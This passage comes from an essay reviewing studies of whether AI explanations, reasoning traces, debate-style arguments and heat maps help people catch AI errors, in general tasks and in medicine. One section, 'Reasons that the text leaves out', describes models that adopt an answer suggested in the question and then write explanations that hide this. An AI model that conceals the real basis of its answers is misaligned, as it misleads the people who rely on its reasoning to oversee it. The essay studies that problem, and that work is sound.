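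People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who found the task harder tended to do better when the AI was wrong. Average trust and liking were also lower with forcing, but not significantly. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly benefited people who enjoy thinking hard, but the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 29% in this group and from 9% to 26% among the others. Only the first group improved significantly at the full task, which also required the best substitute, and they got it right just 11% of the time.

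Later evidence is less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* describes a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of psychiatric violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard. *Justified or Just Convincing?* summarises earlier research as showing that forcing reduces overreliance without making people better at deciding when to rely on the AI. This fits the small change in accuracy in the meal experiment.

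### When people lack the knowledge to judge

Anyone who keeps going through a hard maze will find the one right exit. Many decisions are hard because several answers seem plausible, and more effort may not settle which is right. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied this second kind of difficulty in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. Two hundred people read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. They all saw an AI's answer, and 97 of them also saw highlights of the words that counted most for and against it.

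The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI:

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. d is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if people are split evenly between the five professions. If 60% of people choose the same profession for a biography, d is 0.5.

Highlights reduced overreliance on the AI when biographies were easy, but the benefit disappeared as difficulty increased, and on the hardest biographies highlights may have increased overreliance. In the maze experiment, by contrast, explanations helped on the hardest task. In both experiments, though, explanations helped when people could check the answer. Someone who already knows that a biography describes a surgeon can see that the AI has relied on the wrong words, which might convince a person who is unsure.

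The trend rests on only 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, many of similar difficulty, so a few unusual texts could have influenced it. But other research is consistent with it. Zhang and colleagues describe a study by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved reliance on a task people knew more about but not on one they knew less about. Fok and Weld note that even the maze requires people to know what counts as a valid path. They also cite older research on group problem-solving, which found that groups accept a right answer only if the members who couldn't find it themselves know enough to recognise it.

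Lack of effort can't easily explain these failures, since the biographies were all short and took about the same amount of reading. Zhang and colleagues also cite research in which people spent longer looking at AI recommendations when the task was harder. But their own experiment doesn't show that participants tried equally hard on every biography. Participants may have given up sooner on those where thinking seemed unlikely to help.

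The cost-benefit account can allow for this with one more term. If s is the chance that a check exposes an error and leads to the right answer, a person should check when

q × s × B > c

On a maze, s is close to 1, so a clearer path or a larger bonus can make checking worthwhile. For a patient looking at a chest X-ray, s may be close to 0, and neither a brighter highlight nor a larger reward would change that. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested payment only on mazes. Offering a large bonus for the hardest biographies would help separate people who had not bothered to check from people who couldn't tell which profession was right, because it should improve only the first group's answers.

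## Does reading a language model's reasoning help people catch its mistakes?

When a language model writes out its reasoning, a reader can look for the step that went wrong without knowing how the model works. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how often people notice such errors. Each of 800 online workers in the US saw a picture and short description of one moral scenario, along with a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. When the researchers had inserted a contradiction into the reasoning, 69% of readers reported an error, but only 39% did when the researchers had removed an important step.

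### Contradictions and missing steps

Park and colleagues used GPT-4V, a model that can interpret pictures, to write sound reasoning for each scenario, and then altered most of it in one of three ways. They deleted a sentence that mattered to the verdict and edited the text to hide the gap, rewrote a sentence to contradict an earlier one, or invented a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. They then asked each reader whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

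| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |

The d′ values come from the formula in the first section, with 15.5% as the false-alarm rate, not from the paper. They show that readers were much better at telling contradictory reasoning from sound reasoning than at noticing a gap. Readers can compare two conflicting sentences with each other, or an invented detail with the picture, but an omission gives them no text to check.

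Park and colleagues acknowledge that some people who didn't report a missing step may have noticed the gap but thought the step too obvious to mention. People leave out obvious steps when they explain things, so it isn't always clear that an omission is an error.

AI models also had more trouble finding omissions than contradictions. Park and colleagues gave the reasoning to six models, which found 30–68% of the omissions and 70–94% of the contradictions. A general request to look for errors turned up 31% of the omissions, while one that described the types of error turned up 79%, with no more false alarms. People might also find more omissions if told what kinds to look for, but the experiment with readers didn't test this.

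### Agreeing with the verdict

Each scenario came in two versions, one with the verdict accepted in the scenario's source collection and one with the opposite verdict. Each person saw only one version. For every kind of reasoning, the verdict changed how many errors people reported.

| Reasoning | Reported an error, verdict right | Reported an error, verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4% | 27% |
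| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |

People caught more flaws when the verdict was wrong, but they also reported far more errors in unaltered reasoning. Calculated as before, d′ for contradictions was about 1.9 when the verdict was right and 1.5 when it was wrong. For omissions, it was about 1.3 and 0.6. These declines are uncertain because each percentage is based on only about 100 people. Still, disliking the verdict seems to have made people more suspicious of all the reasoning, and there is no sign that it made them better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. Some of that suspicion was reasonable, because an argument for a wrong verdict probably contains an error even if the researchers did not plant one.

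People who missed a planted flaw agreed with the verdict more than people who caught it (4.08 against 3.30 on a seven-point scale) and trusted the system more (3.12 against 1.99). These averages alone can't show that agreement made people careless. Participants answered the question about errors first, so finding an error may have lowered their agreement.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone, showing some readers words such as "might" and "perhaps" and others "definitely" and "without doubt". The share who reported an error fell from 50.4% with the hesitant wording to 40.5% with the confident wording, while agreement and trust barely changed. These figures seem to include the unaltered reasoning, because they are too low to be averages over the three kinds of flaw alone, which is how the paper describes them. If so, part of the fall could be due to fewer false alarms. The effect was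 largest for omissions, where readers had the least evidence.

### Reasoning compared with no reasoning

All 800 people in that experiment saw reasoning, so the results can't show whether seeing it made them better or worse at judging the verdicts. Palod and colleagues asked high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to hard science and mathematics problems, and included a group that saw only the answers. They also tested a summary of R1's reasoning, written by a smaller model, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually show users a summary instead of the original text.

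| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that R1's reasoning is "persuasive but not informative" and that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this, because d′, which measures that ability, was at least as high with the full reasoning as with the two-sided arguments. The groups differ mainly in how willing people were to accept an answer. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements and the main text reports no significance tests, so even the differences from the answer-only group are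 uncertain.

Reasoning that looked bad may have helped people judge the answers. When they rated R1's reasoning as helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly, because most of those answers were wrong. Readers may therefore be able to treat confused or repetitive reasoning as a sign that the model is having difficulty. A tidy summary could hide that sign. This would be consistent with the summary's lower d′ (0.39 versus 0.57), although the difference could easily be due to chance.

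### Explanations compared with search results

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with evidence from outside the model. Eighty crowd workers each judged whether 20 claims were true. Half the claims were false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers, so few participants could have known the answers. One group had no help, and a second had ten Wikipedia passages. A third saw a short explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which was given the same passages and first labeled the claim true or false. A fourth saw both the passages and the explanation, and a fifth saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim.

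| Help | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | – |

Overall, people were right about 74% of the time with explanations and 73% with passages, compared with 59% without help. The explanations saved a lot of time, but when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read them did worse than people who were mostly guessing. People with explanations also did slightly worse overall than ChatGPT, which was right on 78% of the claims.

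The explanations may not have caused the harm, because everyone who saw one also saw ChatGPT's verdict, and no group saw the verdict alone. A verdict of "false" with no explanation might have misled people just as often. The result is good evidence that reading an AI's explanation is a poor substitute for reading its sources, but weak evidence about what the reasoning adds to an answer.

When people overruled a wrong explanation, the most common reason they wrote down was that it contradicted itself (40.7% of reasons). For example, one claim concerned Charles Evans Hughes, who died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false and then gave details that confirmed it. One participant said the explanation sounded as if it agreed with the claim.

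In their survey of earlier work, Palod and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a 2025 study of ChatGPT users by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources and inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Together with the high detection rate for contradictions in Park and colleagues' experiment, this is fairly consistent evidence that people can use contradictions as a warning even on unfamiliar subjects. But people don't get this warning when a wrong explanation is consistent.

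People given both the passages and the explanation caught only 43% of ChatGPT's errors, not significantly more than the 35% caught with the explanation alone, even though they could check the explanation against the passages. They spent as long as people given only the passages, and most of those who corrected ChatGPT mentioned the passages. With 16 people per group and about four wrong explanations per person, the study could have missed a moderate improvement. The passages also lacked some of the necessary evidence for nearly one claim in five.

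### Arguments from both sides

If one-sided explanations persuade people to accept wrong answers, showing the opposing case as well might help. In AI debate, two systems argue for different answers, and a person who may know less about the subject than either system judges between them. Si and colleagues liken their two-sided arguments to a single-turn debate, because each side makes its case once and neither replies.

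When the one-sided explanation was wrong, the two-sided version raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56%. When the one-sided explanation was right, the two-sided version lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%, because people no longer had a verdict to follow and sometimes chose the worse argument. Both differences were significant. At these rates, the two-sided version would be better overall only if the model were wrong more than 40% of the time, but ChatGPT was wrong about 22% of the time.

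Palod and colleagues' results fit this pattern. People who saw arguments for and against R1's answers rejected 11 percentage points more of the wrong answers than people who saw only arguments for them, but accepted 6 points fewer of the right ones. At those rates, showing both sides raises accuracy only if more than about 36% of the answers are wrong. Half of the answers in their study were wrong, so accuracy was slightly higher with both sides, at 60.4% against 58.3%. Showing both sides would probably have lowered accuracy if the model had usually been right.

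The reasons people gave Si and colleagues for their judgments suggest when reading arguments for both sides can help. About 42% of the reasons compared how convincing the two arguments were, which helps only if the true side usually has the better argument. Another 27% noted that both arguments supported the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side even when told to, which revealed the answer, but people would not get this clue from a model that can argue well for any claim.

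One false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins, when he was fifth. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated that he was third, and its argument against put him fifth. Both sounded plausible, so a reader who doesn't follow baseball could see where they disagreed but couldn't tell which was right. A reply from the other side would help only if it included evidence that the reader could check. The two-sided arguments did no better than the Wikipedia passages, whether ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was right or wrong.

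### Rearranging the reasoning

Long reasoning is tiring to read, so several researchers have tried presenting it differently. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested four layouts on 125 undergraduates. The students checked solutions, prepared with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to school mathematics problems. One group read ordinary text. The others saw highlighted steps that appeared one at a time, lines of simple code, or a diagram whose arrows connected each number to the next. The three interactive layouts also kept the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution.

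| Layout | Judged correctly | Found the faulty step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine of the ten solutions that each student saw were wrong, so a student who called everything wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. The share of solutions judged correctly therefore can't show whether students recognized errors or were just suspicious. The share of faulty steps found is better evidence, because a student who didn't understand the solution would have to guess among four to seven steps. On this measure, all three interactive layouts did significantly better than text. The differences in time between pairs of layouts were not significant. Zhou and colleagues also report the same overall test result for accuracy,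 fault-finding and time, which is almost certainly a mistake for at least two of them.

All the students had taken mathematics beyond high school, and the problems came from a collection for much younger pupils. The students may have known nothing about AI, but they were skilled enough at the task to solve each problem themselves. Checking the answers was therefore already easy for them, and the layouts made it easier.

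The results in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) seem to show the opposite. Fifty people recruited in university classes checked GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. With plain step-by-step text, they located 95.5% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the sound reasoning. When the model wrote a plan and then carried it out, they located 57.1% of the errors, with 19.2% false alarms. Yet the planned format was the most popular, chosen as a favourite by 26% of people, compared with 22% for plain steps.

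The two studies don't really conflict, because they changed different things. Zhou and colleagues displayed the same solution in four ways, while Lim and colleagues changed the text itself by having GPT-5 reason in different ways. A plan gives people more to read but doesn't make any individual calculation easier to check.

Lim and colleagues' results are also uncertain. The lowest and highest of the six false-alarm rates, 7.7% and 20.8%, would match 2 mistakes in 26 cases and 5 in 24. Each person also checked the same problem in all six formats, some with a planted error and some without, so someone who had just read a sound version could have spotted the error in the next one by comparing them. The formats differed more in how many errors people located, but the paper reports no significance tests for either measure.

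### Software that points to suspicious steps

Software can also mark the steps that look wrong. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool for reasoning that runs to a hundred steps or more. ReasonDiag searches the web for evidence about factual statements and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from the steps before it. A diagram then shows the suspicious steps in red, along with every later step that depends on them.

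On 13 pieces of reasoning that people had labelled sentence by sentence, ReasonDiag found about 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it marked were faulty, so its marks need a lot of checking. Asking GPT-5 about each sentence found 66% of the faulty sentences, and 43% of the sentences it marked were faulty. ReasonDiag's developers accepted the extra false alarms because they expected checking a few marked sentences to be quicker than searching the full text for an error the software had missed.

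Sixteen people from a university then used ReasonDiag on two problems during sessions of about 50 minutes. One was a mathematics student who knew little about AI. She started from the final answer and followed the red lines backwards through 97 steps to a subtraction. Because she knew how to subtract, she could recognise that the model had mistakenly borrowed from the thousands column without reducing it.

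Another participant, a doctoral student in machine learning, checked an answer about baseball statistics from 1977. He was a novice in baseball but not in AI. He noticed that R1 had introduced some figures with "but I'm not sure" and later treated them as established facts, and that one line of reasoning, about the player Roy White, stopped before reaching any result. Most of Park and colleagues' readers missed this kind of gap, but a diagram shows it as a branch that leads nowhere. Finding these weaknesses required no knowledge of baseball, although working out the right answer would have.

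These two cases show how such a tool might help different kinds of users, but not how often it does. Chen and colleagues had no comparison group that read the plain text, and they report people's ratings (6.25 out of 7 for locating errors), not how many errors people found or how quickly.

### Reasons that the text leaves out

Park, Zhou and Lim and their colleagues all used reasoning with inserted errors. These errors had no part in the model's answer, so the experiments measured how well people proofread an argument. Finding out why a model went wrong is harder, because the text may not contain the real reason.

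Suppose a student asks a model a chemistry question and adds that her teacher thinks the answer is B. The model picks B because of this remark, then writes an explanation that never mentions the teacher. If B is wrong, a reader who knows chemistry may find a false step and reject the answer without learning that the model tends to adopt answers suggested in the question. If B is right, every step may be sound, but the same tendency will produce a wrong answer the next time a teacher is mistaken.

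Lim and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which found that models' step-by-step explanations did not always reflect what had determined their answers. Palod and colleagues point to later work with the same conclusion, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They also describe experiments in which the correctness of a model's reasoning was only loosely related to the correctness of its answer, and others in which models reached right answers after producing meaningless text. If so, people can't be sure whether an answer is right or wrong just from checking the reasoning for mistakes.

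Making a model's reasoning more readable doesn't necessarily make it a more accurate account of what the model did. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated reasoning that a program had generated and verified as correct as easier to follow than R1's own reasoning, summaries of it, or explanations written afterwards. A summary may also omit part of a text that was already incomplete.

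The StarCraft players who searched for bugs could be sure that an impossible prediction in their diagram was a real fault, because the diagram came from the AI player's own calculation. A reader of a model's reasoning doesn't have that assurance. Even the omissions in Park and colleagues' experiment were easier to find than an unmentioned motive would be, because removing a necessary step leaves a gap in the argument. The chemistry answer has no such gap, because its argument is complete without mentioning the teacher.

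## What have studies in medicine found?

Clinicians should be well placed to catch an AI system's errors because they know the task, even if they have never studied AI. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI software to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. In an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they had advice from a deliberately biased AI model, and still fell by 9.1 points when they also saw heat maps showing that the model had relied on irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

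### A model that relied on age

The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states, according to The Hospitalist. Each reviewed the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays of nine patients with acute respiratory failure. They made separate judgements about whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways). They assessed the first two patients alone, the next six with ratings from an AI model, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

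Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the AI's ratings and 231 to see only the ratings. Some ratings came from a model trained to be reasonably accurate, and others from models trained to be biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of this model's heat maps, for a patient who did not have pneumonia. The highlighted areas were outside the lungs and reflected signs of age, such as low bone density.

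Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points.

| | Rating only | Rating and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps offset about a fifth of the harm from the biased models, an improvement that was not statistically significant. They also added 1.5 points when the model was sound. The two gains were similar, but the maps should have helped much more with the biased models if clinicians had used them to tell biased models from sound ones.

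The biased models did harm mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients did not have. These errors lowered specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had considered the faulty heat maps obvious and expected clinicians to notice them. But to benefit from one, a clinician had to understand that the colours marked what had most affected the rating, notice that the marked areas were irrelevant to pneumonia, conclude that the rating was unreliable, and then make the diagnosis without it. The map did not show that age was involved, so the clinician would also have had to work out what the bones had to do with the rating. Most students who saw saliency maps of the Breakout agent spotted a similar fault, but their task was to explain the agent, not to treat a patient.

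The experiment was a web survey, and its participants were younger than average. Everyone assessed the two patients without AI first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with the 73%, but not the comparison between people who saw heat maps and people who did not. The figures don't exactly measure how often people caught errors, because a model that predicts pneumonia in everyone over 80 will sometimes be right.

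### What a heat map leaves out

A heat map can mislead even when it marks a relevant area. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that diagnoses melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and highlights the lower left of a mole. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the AI used it. But the same area could also contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, which an AI can learn to associate with cancer. The heat map shows which pixels were important to the diagnosis, but the dermatologist has to guess why.

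A model can also rely on the right area and interpret it wrongly. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* warns that the features that contribute most to correct predictions may also contribute most to incorrect ones. Suppose a model highlights a cloudy patch in the lungs of two patients and diagnoses pneumonia in both. One has pneumonia, but the other has fluid in the lungs from heart failure. Both heat maps look sensible, so they don't help a doctor spot the wrong diagnosis. Heat maps are therefore most likely to expose a model that relies on something irrelevant. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment tested that kind of fault, and clinicians still gained little from the maps.

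Radiologists interviewed for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* also described limits to what they could check. Staging means working out how far a cancer has spread by finding the individual tumours and combining them into an overall judgment. The radiologists said one type of explanation let them verify individual tumours and catch local errors, but not check how the AI had reached the overall stage. They most trusted an explanation that resembled clinical reasoning, though it took more mental effort. Because these were interviews, they show what the radiologists thought they could check rather than how many errors they caught.

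Hospitals can also look for biased models without relying on a doctor to notice something odd in one patient's X-ray. The CLIX-M checklist suggests combining explanations of a model's behaviour across many patients, which may show that a feature such as age has far too much influence. Jabbour also recommends careful validation to find biased models before hospitals use them.

### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

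Chanda and colleagues built an AI that shows why an area matters by naming the features it detects there and outlining each one. It looks for features dermatologists already use, such as black dots at the edge of a mole, and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two features of melanoma. A dermatologist can then check whether the outlined area contains the dots.

In the experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles, first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and its explanation. Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that clinicians diagnosed correctly.

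| | No AI | AI diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreed with the AI overall | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis clearly improved clinicians' accuracy, but adding an explanation did not significantly improve it further. Clinicians agreed with the AI significantly more often when they saw the explanation. They also accepted its errors more often, by 4.8 points, although this increase could be due to chance (95% interval −1.2 to 10.9). Each clinician assessed about 15 images, so each probably saw only about three wrong AI diagnoses.

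There is no sign in the figures that the explanations helped clinicians tell right diagnoses from wrong ones. The AI's balanced accuracy was 81% in a separate test. If it was right on about 80% of the images in the experiment, clinicians accepted roughly 81% of its right diagnoses without explanations and 82% with them, and 63% of its wrong diagnoses without explanations and 68% with them. That gives a d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, of about 0.5 in both conditions. Clinicians' confidence and trust still increased significantly with explanations.

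Why didn't a list of familiar features make errors easier to catch? One likely reason is that clinicians often disagree about which features are present. Chanda and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists of features with the Sørensen-Dice coefficient:

overlap = 2 × features on both lists / (features on list A + features on list B)

If one clinician names three features, another names two and they have one in common, the overlap is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. The average overlap between two clinicians looking at the same image was 0.28, about the same as between the clinicians and the AI (0.27). So a dermatologist not seeing a feature that the AI had named was weak evidence of an AI error, because a colleague might have named it too.

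A follow-up had a more positive result. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, showed 76 dermatologists 16 images each, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and then with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

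The explanations may not have caused this gain, because the dermatologists were seeing the same images for the second time and no group saw them twice without explanations. The dermatologists also disagreed with the AI less often, in 95 of 753 assessments that the researchers analysed with eye-tracking, compared with 109 before. If the AI was more accurate than the dermatologists, agreeing with it more often could have raised their accuracy even if they caught no more of its errors.

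### Arrows on X-rays

The best evidence that explanations help less specialised doctors comes from Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. They gave chest X-rays and diagnostic advice to 106 radiologists and to 117 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often read X-rays but have much less training in it. For some patients, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area that supported the suggested diagnosis. The researchers labelled the advice as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist, but a senior radiologist had prepared all of it, including the arrows.

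With arrows, the internal and emergency medicine doctors' accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points, which was just significant (p = 0.042). The radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4 points, which was not significant. When the advice was labelled as coming from an AI and included arrows, the internal and emergency medicine doctors were right 86.8% of the time, nearly as often as radiologists whose advice was labelled as human and had no arrows (88.0%). Arrows also seemed to help radiologists on the hardest X-ray.

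However, all the advice was correct. Gaube and colleagues asked doctors whether they agreed with it, and counted agreement as a right answer. A doctor who accepted everything without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%, higher than either group. The arrows may have helped doctors see the abnormality for themselves, or they may have made the advice more convincing. The experiment can't distinguish these effects, which would have opposite consequences if the advice were wrong.

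Gaube and colleagues deliberately left out wrong advice because participants saw only eight cases, and a few mistakes could have convinced them that the adviser was incompetent. In an earlier experiment with the same X-rays, doctors often failed to reject wrong advice. The researchers argue that the doctors in the new experiment would have done the same, because both groups performed about equally well with correct advice that had no arrows. But similar performance with correct advice can't show how people would react to wrong advice, particularly when arrows point to the supposed evidence for it.

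*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* found that explanations helped radiologists look for signs of disease in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy was 79.1% when the AI gave no explanations and 83.8% in a separate group whose AI explained its output. Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%. If this is the share of diseased X-rays they identified, the whole improvement came from healthy X-rays. The radiologists would have wrongly called about 32% of these diseased without explanations and 23% with them, because balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of diseased and healthy X-rays classified correctly ((90.4 + 67.8) / 2 = 79.1 and (90.4 + 77.2) / 2 = 83.8).

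This is a useful improvement, since fewer healthy people would need further tests. But overall accuracy doesn't show whether it came from radiologists rejecting more of the AI's mistaken warnings or accepting more of its correct statements that an X-ray was clear.

### When a language model suggests the diagnosis

A language model can give reasons in sentences, which take less guesswork to interpret than a heat map. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written reasons help 101 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and at least one scan, typing in each diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

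Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned participants to work alone or with one of three outputs from GPT-4, a 2023 model. The standard output gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation. The differential diagnosis listed five possibilities in order of likelihood, with a short reason for each. The chain of thought explained step by step how the patient's symptoms and scan led to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes uncorrected in all three.

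| | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Improvement over working alone | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0–30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% | 2.5 points | 63.3–80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Where the last column gives a range, the lower figure is for wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation and the higher figure is for wrong diagnoses with a wrong explanation.

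Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the model's reasoning helps doctors identify and correct its errors. The last column does not support the claim about identifying errors, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the full reasoning as with the standard output. With the full reasoning, they may have been better at finding the right diagnosis after rejecting a wrong one, or they may have accepted more of the right ones. Only the 12.2-point improvement over working alone was significant.

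GPT-4 was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, with 16 correct diagnoses out of 20 instead of 15. That could explain some of the chain-of-thought group's 7.2-point lead over the standard group. A statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right still favoured the chain of thought. But when the researchers looked only at patients for whom all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, they found no significant benefit. The comparison on wrong diagnoses is especially uncertain because it includes only four patients in the chain-of-thought group and five in the standard group.

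When GPT-4 gave radiologists a wrong differential diagnosis with five ranked options, most of them chose the wrong diagnosis at the top. This is the most surprising result, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one explanation too early. GPT-4 was wrong about different patients in each format, so the difference between formats may partly reflect which mistakes were more plausible. Still, a ranked list can offer a doctor alternatives without giving a good reason to prefer one of them.

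A study of rare blood diseases also suggests that adding reasoning doesn't fix bad advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that less experienced doctors made better diagnoses when they saw a language model's list of possible diagnoses, but specialists did not improve. Biased output greatly reduced the benefit, and adding chain-of-thought reasoning did not restore it.

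### Experience and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias in 27 radiologists reading mammograms. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product, then gave their own rating of how suspicious it looked on a standard scale. The ratings they were shown were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, to establish the product's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

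| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. More experienced radiologists did better when it was wrong, but even the most experienced gave the correct rating less than half the time. A hospital that tested its doctors only with correct advice might conclude that an inexperienced radiologist with AI is as good as an experienced one. The experiment did not test explanations, but it shows how many errors they would have to help radiologists catch.

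*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when output is harder to verify. Gaube and colleagues found that less specialised doctors gained more from arrows when all the advice was right, so the doctors who gain most from good advice may also be harmed most by bad advice.

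But less specialised doctors don't always gain more from explanations. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment with 116 clinicians, those with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a special magnifier) benefited slightly more from the explanations. Clinicians who rarely used dermoscopy had the highest accuracy with the AI's diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell the most when they saw explanations. The follow-up found no relationship between experience and benefit from explanations.

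The difference may depend on what a doctor has to know to use the explanation. An arrow can direct an emergency doctor to an abnormality that they would recognise but had overlooked. A statement about "pseudopods", finger-like extensions at the edge of a mole, is less useful to someone who has rarely looked for them. This would explain the results, but none of these experiments compared arrows and named features on the same task. The difference also mostly concerns correct advice. The arrow experiment provides no evidence that explanations help less specialised doctors catch more errors.

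### Little time and late answers

Doctors may also spend too little time on an explanation to check it. In Chanda and colleagues' follow-up, a dedicated eye-tracker counted 25 dermatologists' fixations, the pauses when their gaze rested on a spot. Fixations lasted about 0.31 seconds on average across the study. When the dermatologists agreed with the AI, they made 19.4 fixations per image without an explanation and 22.6 with one. At the average length, that is about 6.0 and 7.0 seconds, so the explanation added roughly one second of looking per image.

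When the dermatologists disagreed with the AI, by the same calculation they spent about 7.7 seconds per image without an explanation and 8.9 with one. They had already seen the images once, so they may have been quicker the second time. Disagreement may also have been more common on difficult images, so we can't conclude that looking longer led them to disagree. But an extra second is very little time to read a list of features and check each against the image.

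Even a careful check may not lead to the right diagnosis. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment were right 73% of the time without AI, so ignoring every biased rating would only have returned them to that level. In the cost-benefit account of checking, this limited accuracy lowers the chance that extra effort leads to a right answer. A doctor who doubts an X-ray rating can order another test or ask a colleague, but either takes far more time than following a line through a maze.

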